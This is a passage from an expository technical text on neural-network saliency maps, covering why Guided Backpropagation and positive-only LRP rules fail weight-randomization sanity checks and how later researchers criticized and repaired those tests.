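| x times u | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| x times v | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation between the two signed maps is exactly 0. Between the absolute maps it is 0.78, although the order within the stroke is reversed. Pixels 3 and 6 have the higher scores in one map and the lower in the other. All the agreement comes from the four black pixels, which score 0 whatever the gradient is.

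Photographs have few black pixels, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree. A pixel's absolute score, averaged over many random vectors, is the pixel's value times a constant, so the average absolute map is the photograph multiplied by that constant. The average signed score is 0. The absolute and signed maps of Inception v3 differed in the same way in the weight test.

Integrated Gradients behaves in the same way. For a linear model f(x) = w · x, the gradient is w at every point on the path from the baseline x′ to x, so its average is also w, and the scores are (x − x′) times w, pixel by pixel. Adebayo and colleagues give half this amount because their derivation has an extra α inside the integral that the standard definition lacks. Halving the scores violates completeness. In the investment example, it would give the bond $52,500 and the startup $5,000, leaving half of the $115,000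 forecast unexplained. The error doesn't affect their argument, since halving every score leaves the picture unchanged. With random w, the gradient map of a linear model is white noise, while the Integrated Gradients map is a noisy copy of the input.

The result also holds for deep ReLU networks without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Doubling the input to such a network doubles the output, and the gradient is the same at every point between the black image and x. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline therefore equals gradient times input exactly. Most real classifiers have biases, so their two maps are only similar.

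### How Guided Backpropagation rebuilds the image

Guided Backpropagation does not multiply by the input, yet its maps look even more like the image than those of methods that do. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that with random weights the method approximately reconstructs the image, regardless of which label it is meant to explain.

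Consider a patch of two pixels with values (2, 1) and eight filters that point in evenly spaced directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and their opposites. Only the four listed filters have positive responses, which are 2, 1, 3 and 1, and the ReLUs block the other four. The active filters all point within 90 degrees of the patch, and their sum is (3, 1), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the patch. (The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Adding up the filters that a patch activates thus gives a vector that points in nearly the same direction as the patch.

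The ordinary gradient also adds up the active filters, but it multiplies each one by a backward signal that can be negative. If the signals for one label are 1, −1, −1 and 1, the sum is (1, −3), and its cosine with the patch is −0.14. If another label has the opposite signals, the sum is (−1, 3). So the gradient depends strongly on the label and doesn't resemble the patch.

Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signals. For the first label it keeps (1, 0) and (1, −1), which add up to (2, −1), and for the second it keeps (0, 1) and (1, 1), which add up to (1, 2). Their cosines with the patch are 0.6 and 0.8. The two sums still differ because two filters are too few to average out the deviations. With hundreds of filters, the method keeps a different random half of the active ones for each label, and both sums approach the direction of the patch.

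The theorem makes this precise for a network with one convolutional layer with ReLUs, followed by a fully connected layer that outputs the logits. It assumes that all weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, that there are many filters, and that each filter is small compared with the image. Nie and colleagues calculate that for filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colors, at most on the order of 1,000 filters are enough for an error below 0.1.

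Filter size matters because a larger patch has more directions to average over. In a fully connected network, where each unit has weights for the whole image, Guided Backpropagation produced only noise with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller image, the picture was worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Under the same assumptions, the plain gradient is random noise. The gradient showed edges in the one-filter network because that network adds up all responses after the ReLU with equal weight, so a uniform region has a uniform gradient. A fully connected layer instead gives each position its own random weight, positive or negative, which turns the uniform background into noise that hides the edges.

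DeconvNet also produces noise in the basic network, because it ignores whether each ReLU was active and so includes filters that point away from the patch. With max-pooling added, DeconvNet starts to rebuild the image too. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest response in each small window, and the backward signal returns only to the unit that produced it. That response is usually positive, so pooling roughly substitutes for the missing ReLU check. The units it selects are not exactly those with active ReLUs, which may explain the texture-like artifacts in DeconvNet maps.

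None of this applies directly to a trained network, whose weights are not independent random numbers. Nie and colleagues argue that training makes the reconstruction partial. Trained filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so patches without edges disappear, and higher layers filter out more of the background. To explain why the label has little effect, they observe that the weights of two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 have almost the same distribution, and infer that all units in this layer send back nearly the same picture. The inference is weak, because two units can have the same distribution of weights but have their large weights on different inputs.

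Their experiments support the conclusion better than this argument does. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two randomly chosen labels and measured the distance between the maps. In both a random and a trained VGG-16, the distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly so that VGG-16 labeled it "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the other two hardly changed. In another experiment, they loaded trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. Once the convolutional layers had trained weights, training the fully connected layers too made almost no difference to the map. This matches the corrected result of the weight test.

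Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, weakened the assumption about the weights by proving that their distribution need not be normal as long as it favors no direction. In VGG-16, random weights from another distribution without a preferred direction reconstructed the image about as well as normal ones. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favor the diagonals, did much worse. The proof also covers rules outside the Guided Backpropagation family, including the version of LRP discussed next. For deeper networks, however, it requires the weight vectors in a layer to be perpendicular and of equal length, which is nearly true of random weights and less true of trained ones.

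### Rules that pass back only positive relevance

The original LRP rule counts negative contributions as well as positive ones. If a unit has relevance 8 and its inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, the inputs receive relevances of 12, 4 and −8. Such large opposing amounts make the maps noisy, so many users prefer the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative contributions. The three inputs then receive 6, 2 and 0. Two related methods, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, also use this rule.

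Sixt and colleagues found a serious problem with the z⁺ rule. Under this rule, passing relevance back through one layer amounts to multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries. The whole backward pass multiplies these matrices together, and each column of the product is the map for one possible starting point, such as the logit for "junco" or "chickadee".

Suppose there are two labels and two pixels, and every layer has the matrix A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Dividing A by 3 would conserve relevance without changing any of the angles.

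| Layers | Product | Cosine between the columns | First pixel's share for label 1 | First pixel's share for label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | 0.80 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | [[5, 4], [4, 5]] | 0.976 | 56% | 44% |
| 3 | [[14, 13], [13, 14]] | 0.997 | 52% | 48% |

After one layer, the first pixel gets twice as much relevance as the second for label 1, and half as much for label 2. The difference between the two pixels' shares of the relevance shrinks by a factor of three with each added layer, from 1/3 to 1/9 to 1/27, so after three layers the maps for the two labels are nearly identical.

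The columns of the first matrix span a cone. If the next matrix has no negative entries, each column of the product is a nonnegative combination of the old columns and stays inside the cone. The cone narrows with each multiplication. In the limit, all columns point the same way and the product has rank one, so it equals cγᵀ for two vectors c and γ. Multiplying it by any vector v gives c times a number. The map therefore always shows c, and the choice of label changes only its scale, which is lost when software normalizes the map for display.

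The theorem of Sixt and colleagues requires the layer matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns. Fully connected layers satisfy the column condition. A 1 × 1 convolution does not, because it never mixes positions. Relevance therefore converges separately at each position. Larger filters overlap and mix positions gradually, which slows convergence.

The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so its relevance to a 16-layer network depends on how fast the columns converge. In simulations with random matrices modeled on VGG-16, the columns became indistinguishable to a computer's precision after seven multiplications. Sixt and colleagues also tested real networks. They replaced the relevance at the last layer with two random vectors, propagated each backward, and measured the cosine similarity between the results. For nearly all the modified rules,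 it reached at least 0.99 in VGG-16 and in ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier. Under the z⁺ rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. In a photograph containing both a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the z⁺ maps for "cat" and "spaniel" were practically the same.

This explains why randomizing the last layer leaves such maps intact, since it changes v, which no longer affects the map. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, add that the rule's normalization makes the size of the weights irrelevant. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by 10 multiplies each contribution and their total by 10, so the shares stay the same. They see this as a form of robustness and offer it as an explanation for the results of the weight test. It can be only part of the explanation, because a limit on the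 size of the scores does not determine which pixels receive them.

Zheng and colleagues reject the rank-one explanation. They argue that if the top layers had no influence, deleting most of their weights would do no more harm than randomizing them. In their experiment on VGG-16, deletion damaged the maps far more. But a layer with most of its weights set to zero is likely to have columns that are zero or perpendicular, a case that the theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against the broad claim that the top layers can never matter than against the theorem.

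Guided Backpropagation falls outside the theorem for another reason. It applies a ReLU to the backward signal, so its backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices. Its failure has to be explained by image reconstruction.

### Methods that avoid the convergence

Negative entries can prevent the columns from lining up. Changing one sign in A gives [[2, −1], [1, 2]], whose columns are perpendicular. Because this matrix only rotates and uniformly stretches, the columns of its powers stay perpendicular however many layers there are. Negative entries don't always have this effect, though. The columns of [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] have a cosine of −0.80, and those of its square −0.976, so they approach opposite directions as layers are added, and the absolute maps become the same.

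Real rules show the same range of behavior. One popular LRP variant gives positive contributions a weight of 2 and subtracts negative ones with a weight of 1, and it still converges. A variant with weights of 5 and 4 converges less on VGG-16 but still converges considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps are noisier.

The gradient avoids the problem because its matrices contain the network's weights with their signs. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients avoid it too, because they average gradients. Grad-CAM also uses an unmodified gradient, and occlusion doesn't send anything backward. The original LRP rule avoids the problem because it is equivalent to gradient times input.

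DeepLIFT was the only modified rule in the study that passed. It sends back differences between the activations for an image and for a reference image, and it keeps positive and negative relevance in separate streams but lets each feed into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that mixing the signs prevents convergence.

Signed relevance makes the maps less stable. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) added a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 on VGG-16. The map from the original LRP rule changed by 1.5%, and those from the other rules changed by 0.06 to 0.11%. They attribute the difference to units whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, where the map can jump when a ReLU switches on. The z⁺ rule has no such jumps at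 a ReLU, but its clean and stable maps depend much less on the label.

### Comparing the maps of different labels

Some researchers keep the rule and try to isolate the small differences between the maps for different labels. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, observed that LRP maps were almost identical for a network's top three labels, and even for ten random labels. Their contrastive LRP computes one map, R, for a label such as "zebra" and another, R_dual, for "non-zebra". The second map starts either from all the other labels or from the zebra's last-layer weights with their signs reversed. The result is max(0, R − R_dual).

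In the three-layer example, the map for label 1 is (14/27, 13/27) and the map for label 2 is (13/27, 14/27). Subtracting the second from the first and setting the negative value to zero leaves (1/27, 0), which identifies the right pixel. But the difference is small, and with ten layers it would be 1/59,049. Normalizing makes the pixel look bright again without restoring any information. Sixt and colleagues therefore conclude that contrastive LRP does not prevent the convergence.

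Gu and colleagues argue that these maps hardly change with the label because the pattern of active ReLUs and the choices made by max-pooling are the same for every label. But that pattern alone can't be the cause, because the gradient also depends on it, and gradient maps did change with the label in the experiments of Nie and colleagues.

Two other repairs change the rule in the last layers. Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation introduces negative entries in the final layer, which makes the maps more sensitive to the label, but additional fully connected layers below it would undo the gain. Composite LRP uses the original rule for the fully connected layers and a positive-weighted rule for the convolutions. On VGG-16 its maps change under randomization, but Sixt and colleagues found that mostly whole regions get brighter or darker, while the details within each region stay the same. They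 conclude that on ResNet-50 the composite rule doesn't prevent convergence across the whole image.

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, proposed a competition between labels instead. Their method computes gradient times input for every label. A pixel keeps a positive score for the chosen label only if no other label gives it a higher score, and keeps a negative score only if no other label gives it a lower one. All other scores become 0.

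| Pixel | Junco | Chickadee | Banjo | Final score for "junco" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

The comparison makes sense only if scores for different labels are on the same scale. For this, Gupta and Arora rely on completeness, which means that the scores for each label add up to its logit if the network has no biases. VGG-19 has biases, but they found that the sum still rose roughly in line with the logit.

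With random gradients, every label is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel. Gupta and Arora conclude that a pixel stays in a label's map with probability 1/k for k labels. A pixel also stays if the label has the lowest negative score there, so 2/k is closer. For the 1,000 ImageNet labels, that leaves only about 0.2% of the pixels. On VGG-19, the map was almost blank as soon as the last layer was randomized. For a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels, the shape of the handwritten 3 disappeared from the map.

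In a trained network, the chosen label's logit is much larger than the others, often two to four times as large, so its scores are higher overall and more of them remain. Gupta and Arora also expect different labels to have their high scores on different pixels. If each of two labels had its high scores on a fifth of the image, those areas would overlap on only about 4% of it.

The method passes the randomization tests largely by construction, because it blanks the map whenever the labels' scores are interchangeable. It would do so even if gradient times input were a poor measure of what a trained network uses. The competition can also remove pixels that matter. Pixel B above contributes more to the junco logit than pixel A does, and painting it gray might well lower that logit, but its final score is 0 because it supports "chickadee" even more. The map therefore shows only the pixels that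 favor "junco" over every other label.

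## Objections to the randomization tests and attempts to repair them

Gupta and Arora's competition between labels shows that a method can pass the weight test because of how it is built, whatever its merits. Critics have also argued that a good method can do badly on the test. Their objections concern how Adebayo and colleagues prepared the maps, which tasks they chose, how they measured similarity, and how much of a network's behavior survives randomization.

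### Signs and multiplication by the input

In the workshop paper that introduced the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues compared only the absolute values of the attributions. On MNIST, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients maps from the original and randomized networks stayed near 1. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, traced most of this correlation to the black background. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, these pixels all score 0, so they share the lowest rank in both maps.

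The agreement that this creates is easy to calculate. If a share p of the pixels scores 0 in both maps and the other absolute scores are unrelated, the rank correlation is

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²).

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are, so two unrelated networks would appear to have almost the same map.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascade and averaged the results over 50 images. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between the absolute maps dropped sharply as soon as they randomized the output layer, then leveled off at about 0.4. Multiplication by the input explains the remaining correlation, since multiplying the images by random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included.

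Displaying positive and negative attribution scores separately also made the change visible. The scores for parts of a handwritten 8 changed from positive to negative during the cascade. The sum of the scores also approached 0, because the network's score for the digit fell. Neither change is visible in a map of absolute values scaled to a fixed range of brightness.

Adebayo and colleagues addressed this point in their main study, which reports signed correlations alongside absolute ones. How people read the maps remains in dispute. A viewer may notice the shape of the 8 and overlook which strokes have changed color, and Sundararajan and Taly concede that visualization needs more work. They argue only that the workshop paper had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy, not that the method is trustworthy.

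In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) blame the multiplication more than the missing signs. They ran the cascade on an Inception network using Integrated Gradients with and without the factor x − x′. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third step on, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half that of the standard version. The rank correlation was close to zero for both versions after the first step, so that measure alone would not have shown a difference between them.

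Without the factor, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. Each score is an average derivative, which measures the output's sensitivity to a pixel rather than the pixel's share of the change. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at the scores both with and without the factor, which is good advice because a pattern that appears only with the factor probably comes from the pixel values.

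They also tested BERT, a language model, after training it further to classify short texts as positive or negative. Even the standard version of Integrated Gradients changed as soon as they randomized the top layer. BERT represents each word or word fragment as a long vector, and the researchers summed the scores of the vector's entries to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in this sum, and the vectors contain nothing like the outline of a bird in an image. Whether Integrated Gradients has trouble with the weight test therefore seems to depend on the kind of input.

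### Tasks where a random network may highlight the right object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that even a perfectly faithful method could produce similar maps for a trained and an untrained network. An MNIST image contains only a digit. An untrained network preserves much of an image's structure, so its map may well highlight the digit, as a correct map for the trained network should. Yona and Greenfeld suspected a similar effect in ImageNet, where a single centered object often fills the photograph.

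They express the problem as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The network and the image both affect the map. The task, meaning the distribution of images and labels, affects both the trained network and the choice of test images. Yona and Greenfeld therefore call the task a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of the network on the map. Their remedy is to compare trained and random networks on several tasks and take a weighted average of the differences:

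Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · P(t | x).

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map of image x for a network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. If the average includes only natural tasks, this is the 2018 weight test.

The task is arguably not a confounder. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights and kept the image fixed, so only the weights could cause a difference between the maps. The task does affect the size of that difference, so the objection is about generalizing from a few familiar tasks to all others. This is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to rule out a method altogether.

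Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a correct saliency map should look different from a random network's map. In one, they picked half of the MNIST images at random, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to detect which images were incomplete, which it did perfectly. On complete digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld accept the earlier finding that this difference is close to zero for an ordinary digit classifier.

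In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify what was added and another to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. The maps of a random network looked different from either.

They also paired small ImageNet photographs, placing the two in random order. One photograph in each pair showed an acorn, an espresso, a banana, an ice cream or a gondola, and the other came from a second group of five classes that included woks and baboons. The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, so the network had to learn to ignore the other one. They trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, to about 77% accuracy on this task. In a pair with an espresso, both methods marked only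 the espresso when applied to the trained network. When the network had random weights or the original ImageNet weights, the methods marked both photographs.

Guided Backpropagation passes this version of the test, but the evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, so it is hard to know how typical these examples are. The experiments also compare networks that may differ in every layer, including the lower ones, on which Guided Backpropagation does depend, so they don't show whether its maps depend on the higher layers. To test this, one could randomize only the higher layers of the espresso network and check whether the map highlights the neighboring photograph again.

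Yona and Greenfeld conclude that if the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass, the test gives no reason to prefer either and may be too weak to distinguish among the many existing methods. They suggest asking which method works best for a given task.

### Noisy maps look sensitive to the weights

Occlusion tests and weight-randomization tests can rank the same methods in opposite orders. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) worked with three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). For the occlusion test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies, one at a time, and recorded how the network's prediction weakened. Over 1,000 images, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated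 Gradients. In the weight-randomization test, Guided Backpropagation and LRP did worse than the gradient-based methods.

Part of the reason lies in how SSIM works. For windows at the same position in two maps, A and B, it is the product of two factors:

(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

Here μ is the mean score in a window, σ² is the variance, and σ_AB is the covariance, which is zero when the two patterns are unrelated. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that depend on the range of the scores. The factor with the means is at most 1, so for unrelated patterns SSIM is at most

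C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

Binder and colleagues proved that among maps with given means and no negative covariance, those with zero covariance have the lowest expected SSIM in absolute value. The constant C₂ in SSIM's covariance factor is usually 0.0009 for scores between 0 and 1. If both windows have a variance of 0.02, the factor's lower bound, reached at zero covariance, is 0.0009 / 0.0409, or about 0.02. The table shows how the factor changes with the covariance at these variances.

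| Covariance | Value of the factor |
|---|---|
| 0.02 (same pattern) | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 0 (unrelated patterns) | 0.02 |

A map of pure noise gets a nearly optimal score in the weight test, although it contains no information about the network. Switching to rank correlation or the mean squared distance between normalized maps doesn't help, because Binder and colleagues proved similar results for both. The mean squared distance can't exceed 2 if the scores average zero and the covariance is not negative, and in their experiments the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to this maximum.

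Very smooth maps, by contrast, can have a high SSIM even when their patterns are unrelated. If each map has a variance of 0.0001, the upper bound for unrelated patterns is 0.0009 / 0.0011, or 0.82. This fits the results for Grad-CAM on Inception v3, where SSIM was high although the maps visibly changed.

Most maps fall somewhere between pure noise and perfect smoothness. Suppose a method's map is the sum of a fixed picture and noise that differs for every set of weights. If the noise has nine times the variance of the picture, the correlation between the maps before and after randomization is only 0.1. The method would look highly sensitive, even though only the noise had changed. Gradients of deep ReLU networks do have noise-like statistics, and Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can't separate the effect of randomization from the noise in a method.

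A good defense of the gradient is that its "noise" is a property of the network. The same weights and image always give the same map, and the map is rough because the function's derivatives are rough. A gradient map therefore depends on the weights and still passes the randomization test. The theorem instead refutes the idea that lower similarity after randomization means a better explanation.

A good result under occlusion does not cancel a failure in the weight test either. The edges of the main object probably matter to most classifiers, so a method that marks strong edges could find important regions without depending on a network's higher layers. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion also has flaws, because it produces implausible images and the result depends on how one alters them. They still prefer it because it tests a method on the trained network that people want to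 explain, while the weight test uses partly randomized networks that nobody deploys.

### Randomized networks that still respond to the same pixels

The cascade begins at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of its steps. At such a step, the network is f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the random higher ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever g is, so a faithful map must give the pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization. For example, if the lower layers respond only to edges, the smooth surface of a lake stays irrelevant until the cascade reaches those layers.

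Binder and colleagues illustrated this with VGG-16. They kept the weights up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five seeds and computed LRP maps. In these maps, lake, grass and bare skin remained irrelevant, while the outline of a fish, a ball and a flagstick remained prominent. The summed activations of layer 12 had a similar pattern, which suggests that the pattern in the LRP maps came from the lower layers, which had not been randomized.

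Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives a group of strong activations, each at least K times as large as any activation in a weak group. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is no more than

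½ − (1/π) · arctan(K / √r),

where r is the number of weak activations per strong one. For K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is 3%. With nine weak activations for each strong one, it is 9%. Binder and colleagues infer that regions with high activations in the last trained layer will usually dominate the map after randomization as well.

ResNets preserve even more, because their skip connections add the input of a block of layers to its output. When only the weights θ inside one block are randomized, the network behaves approximately like a sum A(x; θ) + B(x), where B does not depend on θ. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34 and found that all 1,000 logits, compared for three images, were still clearly correlated with their original values. Randomizing the last convolutional layer also barely changed the LRP map, because most of the relevance passed through the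 skip connection. A faithful map should stay similar if the network still computes similar outputs in a similar way.

This is a strong objection to randomizing one layer at a time, but a weaker one to the cascade, which begins with the logit layer. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet fell to about 0.1%, the level of guessing, as soon as they randomized the top layer. After that, pixels that don't affect the lower layers' output should still score zero, but the other scores for "junco" should change. The argument of Binder and colleagues limits how much change to expect, but it doesn't justify a map that stays identical, as the Guided Backpropagation map did when only the last layer of VGG-16 was random.

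Binder and colleagues suggest comparing maps only at pixels the lower layers respond to, and removing the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They concede that these changes are hard to define formally or must be tailored to each architecture, which would make the test less universal.

### Averaging over noise and measuring complexity

Hedström and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind the criticism above, tried to repair the test. They first reversed the cascade to run from input to output, which disturbs the strong activations immediately. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the SSIM of every method fell faster than in the original order, and the differences between methods shrank. Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, now looked sensitive to them.

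Randomizing the lower layers first avoids the problem of surviving features, but it hides the most useful finding of the original test, which is whether a map depends on the layers that choose the label. Once the lower layers are random, the map can change for that reason alone, so an engineer still has to randomize the top layer by itself to test this.

To deal with noise, Hedström and colleagues proposed a smooth version of the test:

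1. Make 50 copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Compute a map of every copy with the trained network and average the maps.
3. Do the same with the partly randomized network, using the same copies.
4. Compare the two averages by SSIM.

If a method's maps vary from copy to copy, averaging them removes much of the variation and leaves the stable part for comparison. The SSIM of gradient-based methods rose strongly, as expected from the theorem of Binder and colleagues, while that of Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺ rule hardly changed. Increasing the number of copies beyond 50, even to 300, made little difference to the results.

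Noise explained only a small part of the differences between methods. The largest gap in SSIM shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging also turns a gradient map into a SmoothGrad map, so the smooth version of the test does not really evaluate the plain gradient that a user would see. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness may be a property of a method, and that removing it could make the result less representative.

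Their efficient version of the test does not compare two maps at all. It measures whether the map becomes more complex when the whole network is random:

1. Compute the map of the trained network and sort its scores into 100 bins.
2. Calculate the entropy of the bins, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i.
3. Randomize all the weights and calculate the entropy of the new map, ξ̂.
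4. Report the relative increase, (ξ̂ − ξ) / ξ.

The entropy is higher when pixels are spread evenly across the bins than when most fall into a few. With only four bins, shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% have an entropy of 0.94, and shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% have an entropy of 1.33. If randomization changed the first distribution into the second, entropy would rise by 42%. The idea is that a random network's output is uninformative, so a faithful map of it should also contain less information. The procedure needs only two maps per image, doesn't use SSIM, and doesn't require choosing an order in which to randomize the layers.

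However, it has a serious weakness because the bins do not record where the pixels are. If randomization moved every high score from the bird to the branch, the entropy would stay the same and the result would be 0, even though the map had changed completely. The premise is also doubtful, because a faithful map of a random convolutional network need not look like noise.

Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient version to ten methods on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method was consistently best, and Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, contrary to the results from 2018. As a control, they included maps filled with random numbers. These scored lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still ranked slightly above SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or a version of LRP.

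Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests. A reliable test should give stable scores and rankings after a slight disturbance of the images or weights, and different ones after a severe disturbance. In each of 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, at least one of the repaired versions scored higher than the original, though often by a small margin. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original scored between 0.52 and 0.69, the smooth version between 0.53 and 0.69, and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. These scores measure consistency, not whether a test identifies faithful maps. The group had presented both repairs a year earlier in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), and has since added them to Quantus, its software library for evaluating explanations.

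### Object detectors, transformers and new methods

Object detectors find objects in an image and draw a box around each. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues made saliency maps for both the label and the position of the box. They applied the weight test to Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. They judged maps of 15 images by criteria such as whether the texture changed and whether the random network's map resembled an edge image, and combined the results into a score.

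| Detector | Guided Backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

A higher score means greater sensitivity to the weights. The results depended more on the detector than on the method, and Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that some detectors are easier to explain than others. For Guided Backpropagation, a simpler explanation is that EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so the method has no backward signals to block there and acts like the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the maps developed a checkerboard pattern during randomization. The SSIM stayed high because the pattern was similar from map to map, even when it had shifted across the image.

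The study also shows how much passing a test depends on an unstated threshold. At one point, Padmanabhan and colleagues report that all the methods pass the weight test because the maps and the SSIM changed. Yet they conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 produces explanations that pass both tests. They ran the label test with an SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris, and no method failed, though some maps differed only in intensity and texture.

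Researchers have also applied the test to transformers. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) built the Hindered Transformer, which restricts the exchange of information between image patches so that each logit is a sum of contributions from the patches. These contributions form the saliency map. During cascading randomization, the rank correlation with the original map fell below 0.5 and then leveled off. Jeanneret and colleagues infer that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

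A correlation below 0.5 shows only that the map depends on the weights. Sundararajan and Taly obtained 0.42 from a shared input image alone, so a good deal of such a correlation may have nothing to do with training. The architecture is the better argument for these maps, because its scores add up to the logit by construction.

Other researchers introduce methods without including the randomization test in their main comparison. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) split a ReLU network into two networks without negative weights, where the difference between the two outputs equals the original output, and derived new attribution methods from the two parts. Their main table for VGG-16 scores the maps on faithfulness, localization and robustness, but not on randomization. Guided Backpropagation is a competitive baseline in that table, despite its poor results in the weight randomization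 test.

The weight test would have been informative here. Passing gradients back through the two parts involves only matrices without negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues found that maps for different labels converge under this condition. Zimmermann and Loho subtract an offset at each layer to keep the numbers manageable. With a large enough offset, the result is proportional to the original gradient, which may prevent the convergence. Randomizing the last layer would be a quick way to check.

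### Where the critics agree with Adebayo and colleagues

None of these critics disputes the premise of the tests. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a network with maps that do not depend on it. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, as long as the change affects what the network does.

They also agree that the similarity scores can't show which of two passing methods is better. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps of every method they tested changed to some degree, so all of them pass if any change counts. Binder and colleagues would use the score only to decide whether randomization affects a map at all. In the version published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, they warn against making the test a primary criterion for choosing or discarding a method. Adebayo and colleagues had declined to present their own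 results as a verdict on existing methods.

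## Same behavior with different maps, same map with different behavior

The randomization tests change what a network does and check whether the map changes too. Conversely, if an engineer alters a network or an image without affecting the prediction, a map of what the network uses should arguably stay much the same. And if two networks have the same map for an image, a person who relies on the map will expect both networks to react alike when that image changes. Many common methods fail to meet one or both of these expectations, and the failures are easy to calculate by hand for simple functions.

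### Shifting the input

The function f(x) = x₁ + x₂ outputs 1 at the point (1, 0). If an engineer shifts the input scale so that each value is 2 higher, then subtracts 4 from the function to compensate, the point becomes (3, 2) and the output is still 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. The outputs also agree at every other point, so the two versions are the same function in different units.

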